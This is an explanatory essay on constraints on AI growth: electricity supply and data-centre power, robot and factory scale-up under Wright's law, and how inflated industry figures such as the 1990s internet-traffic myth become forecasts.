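The United States once expanded its electricity supply much faster than it does now. Generation rose from 334 TWh in 1950 to 1,535 TWh in 1970, or about 8 percent a year. In 2026, American electricity demand is growing by close to 2 percent, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026).

Connecting people to electricity took longer than generating it. About 8 percent of American homes had electricity in 1907, 35 percent in 1920, 68 percent in 1930 and 94 percent in 1950. Farms got it last because utilities had to run a long line to each one. Data centres have a similar problem today, since bringing power to a site often takes longer than constructing the buildings.

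France changed its electricity supply faster than almost any other country. In March 1974, a few months after oil prices quadrupled, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a large nuclear programme. The state-owned utility, EDF, built reactors to a few standard designs. By 1990 France had more than fifty reactors, and nuclear power's share of its electricity had risen from under a tenth to about three quarters.

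So a determined government can transform a national electricity supply in sixteen years, far less than the half-century or more in Smil's examples. But the first reactors ordered under the Messmer plan didn't supply the grid until 1980. If a country announced a similar programme today and matched the French pace, it would get its first power around the end of 2032. That would help a great deal in the 2030s, but it would be too late to help AI transform the economy by 2030.

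### Colossus 2 and gas on site

Colossus 2 shows how fast a developer can build when it doesn't wait for the grid. According to Epoch AI, land clearing began next to an existing building in February 2025. The site had about 239 MW of IT power by October 2025, 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by June 2026, less than sixteen months after work began. Its owner, xAI (now SpaceXAI), used gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

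Other developers can copy only some of xAI's approach. xAI started with a million-square-foot warehouse and got its turbines largely through Solaris, which already had some and had ordered more. It also took legal risks. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reports that xAI had been running 35 turbines at its first Memphis site with permission for 15, which led to lawsuits.

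Claims about data centre capacity also need checking. When Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site came close to 1 GW a few months later.

A data centre that depends on its own turbines also needs a lot of spare ones. Suppose each turbine produces 100 MW and is available 95 percent of the time. Ten turbines could then power a 1 GW data centre, but the chance that all ten are working at a given moment is only $0.95^{10}$, or 60 percent. With $n$ turbines, the chance that at least ten are working is

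$$\sum_{k=10}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.95^{k}\,0.05^{\,n-k}.$$

With fourteen turbines, the site has enough power 99.96 percent of the time and is short for about four hours a year. This calculation assumes that turbines break down independently, but one broken gas pipeline could stop them all. The IEA estimates that sites need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than they use.

There aren't enough gas turbines for every data centre to generate its own power on site. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year for the whole world. The IEA expects the industry to be adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. Powering them all with on-site gas would take about 34 GW of turbines a year, or well over half of current production, allowing 20 percent for cooling and 40 percent for spares.

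Developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power, but *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, puts the amount under construction at only 5.6 GW. The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, and expects on-site projects to cover 6 to 13 percent of the growth in American data centres.

### Flexible demand and China

Data centres could connect to the grid sooner if they agreed to use less electricity at the busiest times. Utilities size the grid for a few hours of peak demand each year, so it has spare capacity most of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that American grids could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly consumption. For one data centre, that is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year.

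An operator can draw less power from the grid by pausing a training run, moving work to another site or switching to batteries. This is harder for a service that people are using, and owners of expensive chips dislike leaving them idle. Still, the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* finds that flexible connections and better grid technology could allow up to 1,600 GW of projects to go ahead in the near term, out of over 2,500 GW waiting for connections worldwide. These projects include power plants and storage.

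China is the best evidence that a large country can still increase its electricity supply quickly. The IEA expects Chinese demand to grow 5.5 percent in 2026. China uses more than 10,000 TWh a year, so that growth is about 550 TWh, slightly more than the increase the agency expects from all the world's data centres in five years.

China builds faster, but most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Smil attributes China's speed partly to an authoritarian government that can overrule local opposition, and says he would not want to live under such a system just to build faster.

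### Votes against data centres

Local opposition has become a serious obstacle in the United States. Data Center Watch, cited by the IEA, counted 20 projects, together worth an estimated $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), from the news site Political Wire, reports that they sided against the industry almost everywhere. The news organisation Capital B reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents' complaints included electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

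The complaint that data centres raise electricity bills is sometimes justified. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains that a new data centre can raise prices where supply is tight, because the utility has to invest in more capacity. Where there is plenty of spare capacity, it can lower prices, because the grid's fixed costs are spread over more customers.

If a town refuses a data centre, the total number built may not fall, because the developer can build elsewhere. At least 37 US states were offering tax incentives to data centres in late 2025. But a site with a strong grid connection is hard to replace, and moving to another town can mean joining another queue for a grid connection. Bans covering a wider area would limit construction more. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, although it has since started inviting applications again.

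### How much this slows AI

Expensive electricity is unlikely to stop developers. An advanced AI data centre costs at least $40,000 per kilowatt, including the chips, or $8,000 a year over five years. Running one kilowatt all year costs about $530 at $60 per megawatt-hour, a low American grid price. At $200, a typical IEA estimate for on-site gas with less reliable turbines, it costs about $1,750. The more expensive power raises the total yearly cost by only about 14 percent. If the equipment sat idle for a year waiting for a grid connection, the owner would waste $8,000 per kilowatt, more than six times the extra cost of on-site power.

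Delay is the larger problem. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase 39-fold in four years. At the 1.7-fold annual rate implied by the IEA's projection, the same increase would take about seven years. Shortages of memory and other parts account for some of the three extra years, so electricity alone probably causes a shorter delay.

Plans for the largest sites also suggest that growth will slow. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the record-holding site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, 2.2 times New Carlisle's present power. With chips improving by 35 percent a year, computing capacity would double every ten months. Another company could still build a larger site before then, because Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946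 MW in less time. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra in 2023.

Electricity could become a harder limit in the 2030s, although the IEA thinks growth could exceed its projection after 2030 as manufacturers and grid operators catch up. If AI's electricity use kept growing by 50 percent a year, it would reach about 8,600 TWh in 2035, more than a quarter of the electricity the world uses today. AI's share of the supply can't keep rising at that pace for long. Once it stops rising, AI's computing power can grow only as fast as electricity supply and chip efficiency together allow. If supply grew by 8 percent a year, as in postwar America, and efficiency by 35 percent, computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year.

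## Factories, robots and learning by producing

Turbines, transformers and memory chips are all made in factories. If the number of factories could grow quickly, most of the shortages that now hold back AI would be short-lived. Some people expect AI to make this happen by directing human workers and later robots. Their case relies partly on a pattern that the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described in the 1930s. The more of a product manufacturers have made, the more cheaply they can make it.

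### Wright's law

In a 1936 article on the cost of aeroplanes, Wright proposed that

$$C(n) = C_1 n^{-b},$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit, $n$ is the number made so far, $C(n)$ is the cost of the latest one and $b$ sets how quickly costs fall. Suppose each doubling of $n$ cuts the cost by 20 percent. Then $2^{-b} = 0.8$, which gives $b = 0.32$. If the first aircraft costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs about $107,000.

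Each doubling takes as many new aircraft as the factory has ever made. If a factory has made 100 aircraft and makes 100 more each year, its next 20 percent cost cut takes one year, the one after that takes two, and the next takes four. Costs fall at a steady rate only if output keeps growing. If output grows at a continuous rate $g$, costs fall at the rate $bg$, so when output grows at a rate of 50 percent a year, costs fall at a rate of 16 percent a year. Moore's law, applied to costs, also predicts a steady percentage fall, so the two laws are hard to tell apart when output grows steadily.

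Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close. A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that forecasts from the two laws are usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

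Under Wright's law, a sudden jump in production brings many years of cost cuts at once, whereas under Moore's law costs depend only on the date. Peacetime data can't easily show which law is right, because lower prices also increase sales. The Second World War is a better test, since governments ordered weapons for military reasons, whatever they cost. American production in those years suggests that experience caused about half of the fall in costs, and that the other half would have come with time anyway.

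Wright's law also covers less than people sometimes assume because Wright studied improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. His data could show propeller aircraft getting cheaper, but not how long it would take to invent the jet.

### Aircraft and Liberty ships

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled each year on average. Denain and Rivière (2026) report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, that annual growth in fighter output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Annual growth in tank output rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold. Synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, still took four years to become a large industry. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 and did not reach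 its target of one bomber an hour until 1944.

The economy as a whole grew by only about 75 percent between 1940 and 1944. Even that was exceptionally fast, and it began when roughly 15 percent of the workforce was unemployed. Aircraft production could grow sixteenfold because the government moved workers, materials and whole car factories into it.

The Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, is the most famous example of wartime learning. Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, reports that 16 yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships in four years. Workers assembled large sections elsewhere in the yard, which freed each berth sooner for the next ship. Between December 1941 and December 1944, the labour needed to build a ship fell by 55 percent, from roughly 1.1 million hours to half a million.

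Buying more cranes and welding machines also reduces the hours a yard needs per ship, but economists long treated the decline in hours as a clean case of learning by doing. Thompson (1997), an early draft, used archive records to study Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Output and equipment per worker rose together there, while quality, measured by a ship's chance of developing serious fractures, fell. The draft attributed virtually all the gain in output per worker to equipment, lower quality, new methods and fuller use of the yard. The published version, Thompson (2001), is more cautious, finding that the new equipment data change estimates of learning and that part of the gain came from lower quality.

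So the shipyards are good evidence that output per worker can double in three years, but weaker evidence that experience alone causes the doubling. Anyone who extends the shipyards' productivity curve into the future is also assuming a great deal of new equipment and perhaps some loss of quality, such as cracked hulls.

### Factories that build factories

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human labour has always limited industrial growth. A firm can keep buying machines, but eventually it has nobody to run them. If AI and robots could do almost all the work, they could build more factories and robots, which could then build even more. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an *industrial explosion*.

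Their example assumes that automated factories can double their number in two years if all of them work on building more, and that three quarters of them do. The stock then grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. Construction times make this plausible for a single plant. Tesla's Shanghai car factory took ten months to build by their account, and Denain and Rivière put the time from groundbreaking to trial production at eight months. But Tesla could buy its machinery and parts from existing suppliers, whereas doubling the whole stock of factories means doubling the suppliers too.

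MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. Their example robot costs $100,000, works five times the hours of an employee paid $50,000 a year, and needs $25,000 a year for power and upkeep. At the employee's hourly wage, it would earn $225,000 a year after those expenses and recover its price in under six months. This explains why investors would rush in, but not how fast factories can make robots. The calculation also values robot labour at a human wage, and its price would fall well below that once robots were common.

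Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, developed the argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robot factories copy themselves about once a year, using roughly today's physical technology. Eventually, machines that build things atom by atom copy themselves in days or weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the same stages and the case for weekly doubling times.

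Wright's law is part of the reason they expect growth to speed up. If a robot that costs 20 percent less also takes 20 percent less time to reproduce, successive doublings take 1 year, 0.8 years, 0.64 years and so on. After 11 doublings, the doubling time is about a month, and only 4.6 years have passed. The whole infinite series adds up to

$$\frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5 \text{ years},$$

so this is another curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and it must stop being true before then.

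It is also very sensitive to the rate of learning. If experience accounts for only half of the effect, as the wartime evidence suggests, each doubling cuts the time needed for the next by about 10.6 percent. Reaching monthly doublings then takes 22 doublings and nearly nine years. Starting from the world's present 5 million factory robots, 11 doublings give 10 billion robots, while 22 give 21 trillion, or over 2,000 for every person alive. Improvements that come with time regardless of output would help, but doublings that take only months leave little time for them.

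### Counting what every industry needs

A more careful estimate comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Binder used American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment and buildings each one holds. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$x = Ax + gKx.$$

Here $x$ lists the output of every industry, $A$ gives the inputs used up per unit of output, $K$ gives the equipment and buildings needed per unit of yearly output, and $g$ is the growth rate. Everything the economy makes either gets used up or becomes new capacity.

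With one industry, this reduces to $g = (1-A)/K$. If the industry uses up half of its own output and needs equipment worth nine months of output, then $g = 0.5/0.75 = 0.67$ a year, a doubling time of just over a year. Binder gets about one year for the full tables, or somewhat under two years after allowing for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months.

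This calculation addresses the objection about Tesla's suppliers because the tables include the steel, electricity and machinery. It also requires no new science. But it assumes AI that can do any human job and robots that can do the physical work, and it estimates how fast an economy would grow once it was already automated. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its output even after AGI arrives, because it has few robots and too few machine tools to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two the second.

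Some work may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it, because everyone else could move to that task. This is a good reply if most people can learn the remaining tasks. If only a few thousand specialists can do them, the limit comes much sooner.

### The robots of 2026

The number of factory robots is far from doubling every year. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the world's stock grew 9 percent in 2025, and that factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year. The federation forecasts that annual installations will grow about 7 percent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

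Factories still have few robots relative to their workforce, on average. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026), there are 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide and 1,066 in South Korea. If the workforce stayed the same size and the number of robots grew 9 percent a year, the world would take about 23 years to reach South Korea's level. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement. The growth rate therefore mainly reflects demand for such arms, and a robot that could do most manual jobs would sell much faster.

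Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very small base. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports Counterpoint Research's count of more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter and 38,000 so far in 2026. Estimates for all of 2025 range from just over 13,000, by the research firm Omdia (Fortune, 2026), to about 18,500.

Analysts disagree about how humanoid robots are being used. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that about 70 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. TechNode (2026) reports a different count, with more than 70 percent in industrial and commercial uses, though "commercial" may include robots that greet customers. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*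 (2026) reports that most of the latest growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

Humanoid robots in industry do narrow jobs. Sellers reports that Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia, a small volume for a large distribution centre. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, robots made by Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in 11 months before Figure retired them. The consultancy Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in regular production use in factories and supply chains through 2028.

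Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in the last quarter of 2026. Elon Musk said Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint, for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Tesla's design may need a different mix of gears, but suppliers would probably have to expand before Tesla could make a million a year.

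Denain and Rivière also estimate how many humanoid robots could be built if robots became able to do most manual work and demand exploded at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If each robot did the work of five people, a year's production of 10 million would replace 50 million of the world's more than 3 billion workers. The estimates leave out the effect of robots helping to build robots, which would raise the later numbers more than the early ones.

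### Mines, machine tools and skilled hands

Recent mines took more than 15 years on average to go from discovery to production, though most of that time went to exploration, permits and finance, and construction took only two or three years. Binder argues that mining matters little because it makes up about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow growth. This addresses the cost of mining but not the time it takes to open new mines, since even a cheap input can limit production if nobody can get more of it.

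Mining probably wouldn't be a serious limit on the first waves of robots. Ten million humanoids at 60 kilograms each would weigh 600,000 tonnes, while the world makes nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel a year. Mining would become a serious limit later if the whole economy kept doubling and needed twice as much copper each time.

Machine tools, which cut and grind metal parts, matter sooner because factories need them to make reducers, motors and other machine tools. The wartime record makes the industrial explosion look more plausible. The value of American machine-tool output rose roughly sixfold between 1939 and 1942, doubling about every 14 months. This expansion is one of the closest historical parallels to machines multiplying themselves, although people ran every machine, often on extra shifts.

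The war also showed that an industry can grow without waiting for experienced staff. Shipyards replaced riveting with welding and split the work into simple tasks that newcomers could learn in weeks. An AI that watched through a headset and explained each next step might shorten this training further. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would take only about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Setting up the most precise equipment is harder to teach. TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona chip plant by a year because it lacked workers who could install the machinery.

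| Assumption | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| A large factory takes under a year to build | Tesla in Shanghai |
| Output of a complex machine doubles yearly for several years | American military aircraft, 1940–44 |
| Costs fall about 20 percent per doubling, for 16 doublings | Solar panels since 1976 |
| Society reinvests most of what it produces | None; China has invested a little over 40 percent |
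| Machines do nearly all physical work | None |
| A whole economy doubles in one or two years | None; China took about seven years during its boom |
| Industry doubles in days or weeks | None, except among living things such as fruit flies |

No economy has doubled in a year, but the historical record includes none that could manufacture its workers, so it can't show how fast such an economy would grow. Hadshar and Davidson's first stage is easier to judge, because it still relies on human workers. A tenfold rise in physical output within a few years would far exceed what the United States achieved in the war, when it had idle workers and a government that could order factories to change what they made.

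Robots already build robots to a limited extent. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used its own robots to assemble new ones since the early 2000s, sometimes for weeks without staff on the line. This did not start an industrial explosion, because people still designed the robots, repaired the machines and did most of the work at the suppliers. Such an explosion requires AI to take over those jobs too.

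## How industry statements become forecasts

Many figures about AI come from companies that sell it, or that sell the chips, buildings and robots it needs. As others repeat these figures, people can start to mistake a sales estimate for an established fact. The best-documented case is from the late 1990s, when officials, journalists and investors came to believe that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days.

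### A number that had once been right

Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation paid for the internet's *backbone*, the long-distance lines that join smaller networks, and measured its traffic, which was doubling about once a year. Then web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in the general public. Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, estimated in *Growth of the Internet* (2001) that American backbone traffic rose from 16.3 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, a 92-fold increase, or a doubling every 112 days. In 1997 growth slowed to roughly one doubling a year.

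The 100-day figure first appeared in print that year, as it stopped being true. Inktomi, which sold software for storing copies of popular web pages closer to their readers, published a white paper quoting Michael O'Dell, the chief scientist of UUNET. UUNET was one of the largest backbone companies and belonged to the telephone company WorldCom. O'Dell estimated that traffic was doubling every 100 days and expected demand to far exceed supply. Both companies stood to gain sales from fears of a capacity shortage.

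In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce published the figure twice in *The Emerging Digital Economy*. The department's staff attributed it to UUNET as an estimate in a chapter on building the internet, but in the introduction they stated it as fact and named the company only in an endnote. The Associated Press then reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said". Dreazen of the *Wall Street Journal* found in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002) that WorldCom was the only source behind the Commerce report and similar ones from the Federal Communications Commission.

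UUNET's executives may have been talking about capacity rather than traffic. Odlyzko told a mailing list of network engineers in 2010 that they mostly meant the capacity of their own network, which was gaining market share. At a conference in 1998, an industry insider asked the WorldCom executive John Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, but neither seems to have noticed the difference. According to Odlyzko, O'Dell wrote at the end of 2000 that traffic was doubling once a year while capacity grew eightfold. Vint Cerf, an architect of the early internet who worked for WorldCom, told Dreazen that the company had honestly described the demand it saw from its customers.

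The claim that capacity grew eightfold a year doesn't hold up over long periods either. Odlyzko's slides, *Internet growth myths*, start from UUNET's boast that it had enough 622-megabit lines to circle the Earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. The slides compound seven years of growth where there were only six. Even with six, UUNET would have had only about one mile of such line at the end of 1994 (250,000 divided by $8^6$, or 262,144). That equals roughly 380 miles of the slower lines then in common use, far too little for a company already selling service across the United States.

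### Seventeen million times

Anyone could have checked the claim about traffic with one measurement and some arithmetic. A doubling every three months is four doublings a year, or 24 between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. That gives

$$2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216.$$

Traffic grew an estimated 1,200 to 2,100 times, mostly during the spurt of 1995 and 1996. The table compares Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates with the growth people believed in.

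| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | With a doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 4,200 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 67,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 17 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 270 million |

The estimates after 1994 are rough because most companies kept their traffic secret, but no plausible error could explain a difference of about 10,000 times. Odlyzko also calculated in *Internet growth* that the larger number, shared among 500 million people, would mean 1.5 million bits a second for each user, day and night. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits a second and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

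Odlyzko asked engineers from the period what they remembered. Those at the large networks had mostly stopped believing the figure by the late 1990s, but they said little in public. Some didn't want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at Genuity, another large backbone company, feared that a lower figure would make people think the company was losing market share.

AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, while Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked elsewhere in the company, had published an estimate of twofold. At the end of 2000 Odlyzko presented the evidence to the division, which accepted it. AT&T's own internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the lower estimate meant that its market share was doubling each year, not shrinking. Many of those present seemed disappointed even so, as a shrinking share had been a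 good argument for a bigger budget.

### Fibre, and railways before it

Investors acted on the false figure. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts in late 2000 as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand. Someone who believed it at the start of 1997 would have expected traffic to grow about 25,000-fold in four years, but traffic grew between 13- and 23-fold.

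More than a dozen companies built expensive networks. Dreazen reports that by 2002 the industry was using 2.7 percent of the fibre installed in the United States, and that transmission prices had fallen by an average of 65 percent in each of the previous two years, to about an eighth of their former level. Most of the long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy. The bankruptcies are better evidence of overbuilding than the 2.7 percent figure, which overstates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than putting extra fibre in it, so it makes sense to lay plenty of spare fibre.

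The myth was not the only cause. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, by Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), argues that the boom makes sense only in the context of new technology and changed regulation. A 1996 law had opened telephone markets to competition. New optical equipment also let each fibre carry far more data, so even a correct traffic forecast would have overstated the need for fibre. Sidak, in *The Failure of Good Intentions*, puts more of the blame on WorldCom, for false traffic reports as well as accounting fraud.

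A company could suffer from the myth without believing it. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, planned for traffic to double once a year. Odlyzko (2023) argues that both its expansion on land and the cables built by rivals inspired by the myth helped to ruin it.

Many investors also assumed that capacity would create its own demand. Jack Grubman, an influential analyst, compared bandwidth to an attic in 1998, writing that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". Data from Switzerland's university network suggest otherwise. Between 1996 and 2001, the capacity of its link to the United States grew 165 percent a year, while traffic grew steadily at 88 percent a year. Tripling the capacity of the badly congested link at the end of 1998 produced only a small, brief spurt in traffic.

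Odlyzko concedes that the true growth rate was still unprecedented. Telephone networks were growing by about 10 percent a year, and companies were selling capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts. With traffic doubling every year, a customer would need eight times as much capacity after three years, so the old way of planning no longer worked. Odlyzko thinks the myth may have done some good by making people notice this. Someone who dismissed the internet as a fad because the 100-day claim sounded absurd would have made a worse mistake than someone who believed the claim.

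During Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s, Parliament authorised thousands of miles of new line based on optimistic traffic forecasts. George Hudson, the most famous promoter, paid shareholders high dividends out of the capital they had invested. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Over roughly the same period, the network grew from around 2,000 miles to more than 6,000, and the country used it for the next century.

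A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI works. Not every boom ends badly, although Odlyzko notes that people commonly think it must, and quotes the economist Paul Krugman's remark that "bubbles always burst sooner or later". Britain had an earlier railway boom in the 1830s, and by the early 1840s its main lines were paying good dividends. That success helped to set off the later mania.

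### From promise to evidence

Sociologists have a general account of what happened to UUNET's number. In his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described how promises about a technique become requirements for the people developing it. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), Borup, Brown and colleagues argue that expectations affect the present because they attract money and shape what firms prepare for. In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), Brown and Michael add that expectations matter most before a product has proved its value, when its backers still have to keep investment coming.

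The process starts with a promise, such as O'Dell's estimate. Once enough people accept it, companies adopt it as a target. It then becomes a requirement, and anyone who plans for less has to justify it. One of the engineers Odlyzko consulted apparently recalled marketing staff insisting on twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary, though Odlyzko had not yet confirmed the story. Finally, the work done to meet the requirement looks like evidence for the promise. Equipment makers had fallen behind during the spurt of 1995 and 1996, so capacity grew very quickly in 1997 and 1998 as they caught up, which made the claim about traffic more believable.

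Industry statements can become misleading forecasts without anyone lying, because people can drop the qualifications when they repeat a figure. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that people who produced technical knowledge were often less certain of it than the managers who relied on it. Similarly, someone who copies METR's chart, AI's best-known trend line, can easily leave out its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

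Moore's law went through all these steps and came true. Gordon Moore extrapolated his 1965 forecast from only a few years of data. From the early 1990s, the American chip industry published roadmaps that listed what each new generation of chips would require and when. A new generation needs better lithography machines, chemicals and design software at the same time, and no supplier wants to be ready years before the others, so the roadmap gave them a common date. A chipmaker that planned for slower progress could expect its rivals to overtake it, so each one spent what it took to keep up. Every generation that arrived on time made the next roadmap more credible. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute Moore's law to the interaction of technology, economics and sociology, not to a law of nature.

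This worked for chips and failed for fibre mainly because chipmakers largely controlled the number they were forecasting. They could put more components on a chip by spending more on research. Network companies could lay more fibre, but they couldn't make the public send 16 times as much data every year. Even for chipmakers, believing in a target wasn't always enough to meet it. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, for example, was long delayed.

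AI developers can make models more capable by buying more compute, as long as chips and electricity are available, so a shared belief in rapid progress may help to produce it. But customers decide how much to use the models and what to pay for them, so a forecast of AI revenue or economic growth is more like the forecast of internet traffic than like Moore's law.

### What depends on the AI forecasts

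Some of the best-known forecasts of AGI come from people whose employers need investors to believe in it. Hassabis and Legg work for Google, whose parent company must justify its huge spending on AI infrastructure. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. The Associated Press reported that the sale raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, and that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors buying at that price are counting on a great deal of growth.

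Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a securities filing of 2 November reported by Fortune. That is about 13 years of revenue at the current rate of $17 billion a quarter. Revenue grew 47 percent in the latest quarter. If it keeps growing that fast for a year, it will reach nearly $320 billion a year, and the commitments will equal less than three years of revenue. If growth stops, the company can't pay, so in van Lente's terms, the contracts turn a forecast into a requirement.

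Lenders are also exposed. Reuters reported in late November 2026 that the Bank of England saw growing risks to the financial system from borrowing for AI, with the largest cloud companies on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

Financing is circular when a supplier gives a customer money to buy the supplier's products. In 2023 the start-up Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and others while building a cluster of about 22,000 Nvidia chips. Some of Nvidia's investment could return to it as sales, and outsiders might take those sales as independent proof of demand. Within a year, Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff.

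Academic researchers also face pressure to promise too much. Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 British AI specialists for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Edinburgh thesis. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. They also complained that hype could harm their work by leading people to expect, or fear, more than they could deliver. Galanos adds that influential public figures without technical training did much to spread both utopian and apocalyptic predictions.

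### Who answers the surveys

Surveys of AI researchers should be less biased than statements by chief executives, because most respondents have no company to promote. Self-selection may still skew the results, because researchers choose whether to enter the field and whether to reply. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part in the 2023 survey, whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

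Suppose that 20 percent of all researchers expect AGI soon. They find the subject exciting, so 30 percent of them answer, while only 11 percent of the others do. The share of respondents who expect AGI soon is then

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.11} = 0.41,$$

about twice the true share, and the overall response rate is still 15 percent. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened in 2023. The bias could also run the other way, if people at the leading companies are too busy to answer or not free to.

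An older survey shows that the choice of group matters. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups by what year there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers who replied. Rewording the question can make as large a difference. The gap also doesn't show which group was right, because people may attend AGI conferences because they expect AGI soon, but they may also have thought about it more.

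### Critics of the hype, and of its critics

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think overselling has been part of AI from the start. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from their book *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that the field's founders won Cold War military funding with huge claims, little evidence and goals that kept changing. They say today's companies do the same to raise their stock-market valuations. But they accept that some narrow uses of machine learning work well, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan need most attention.

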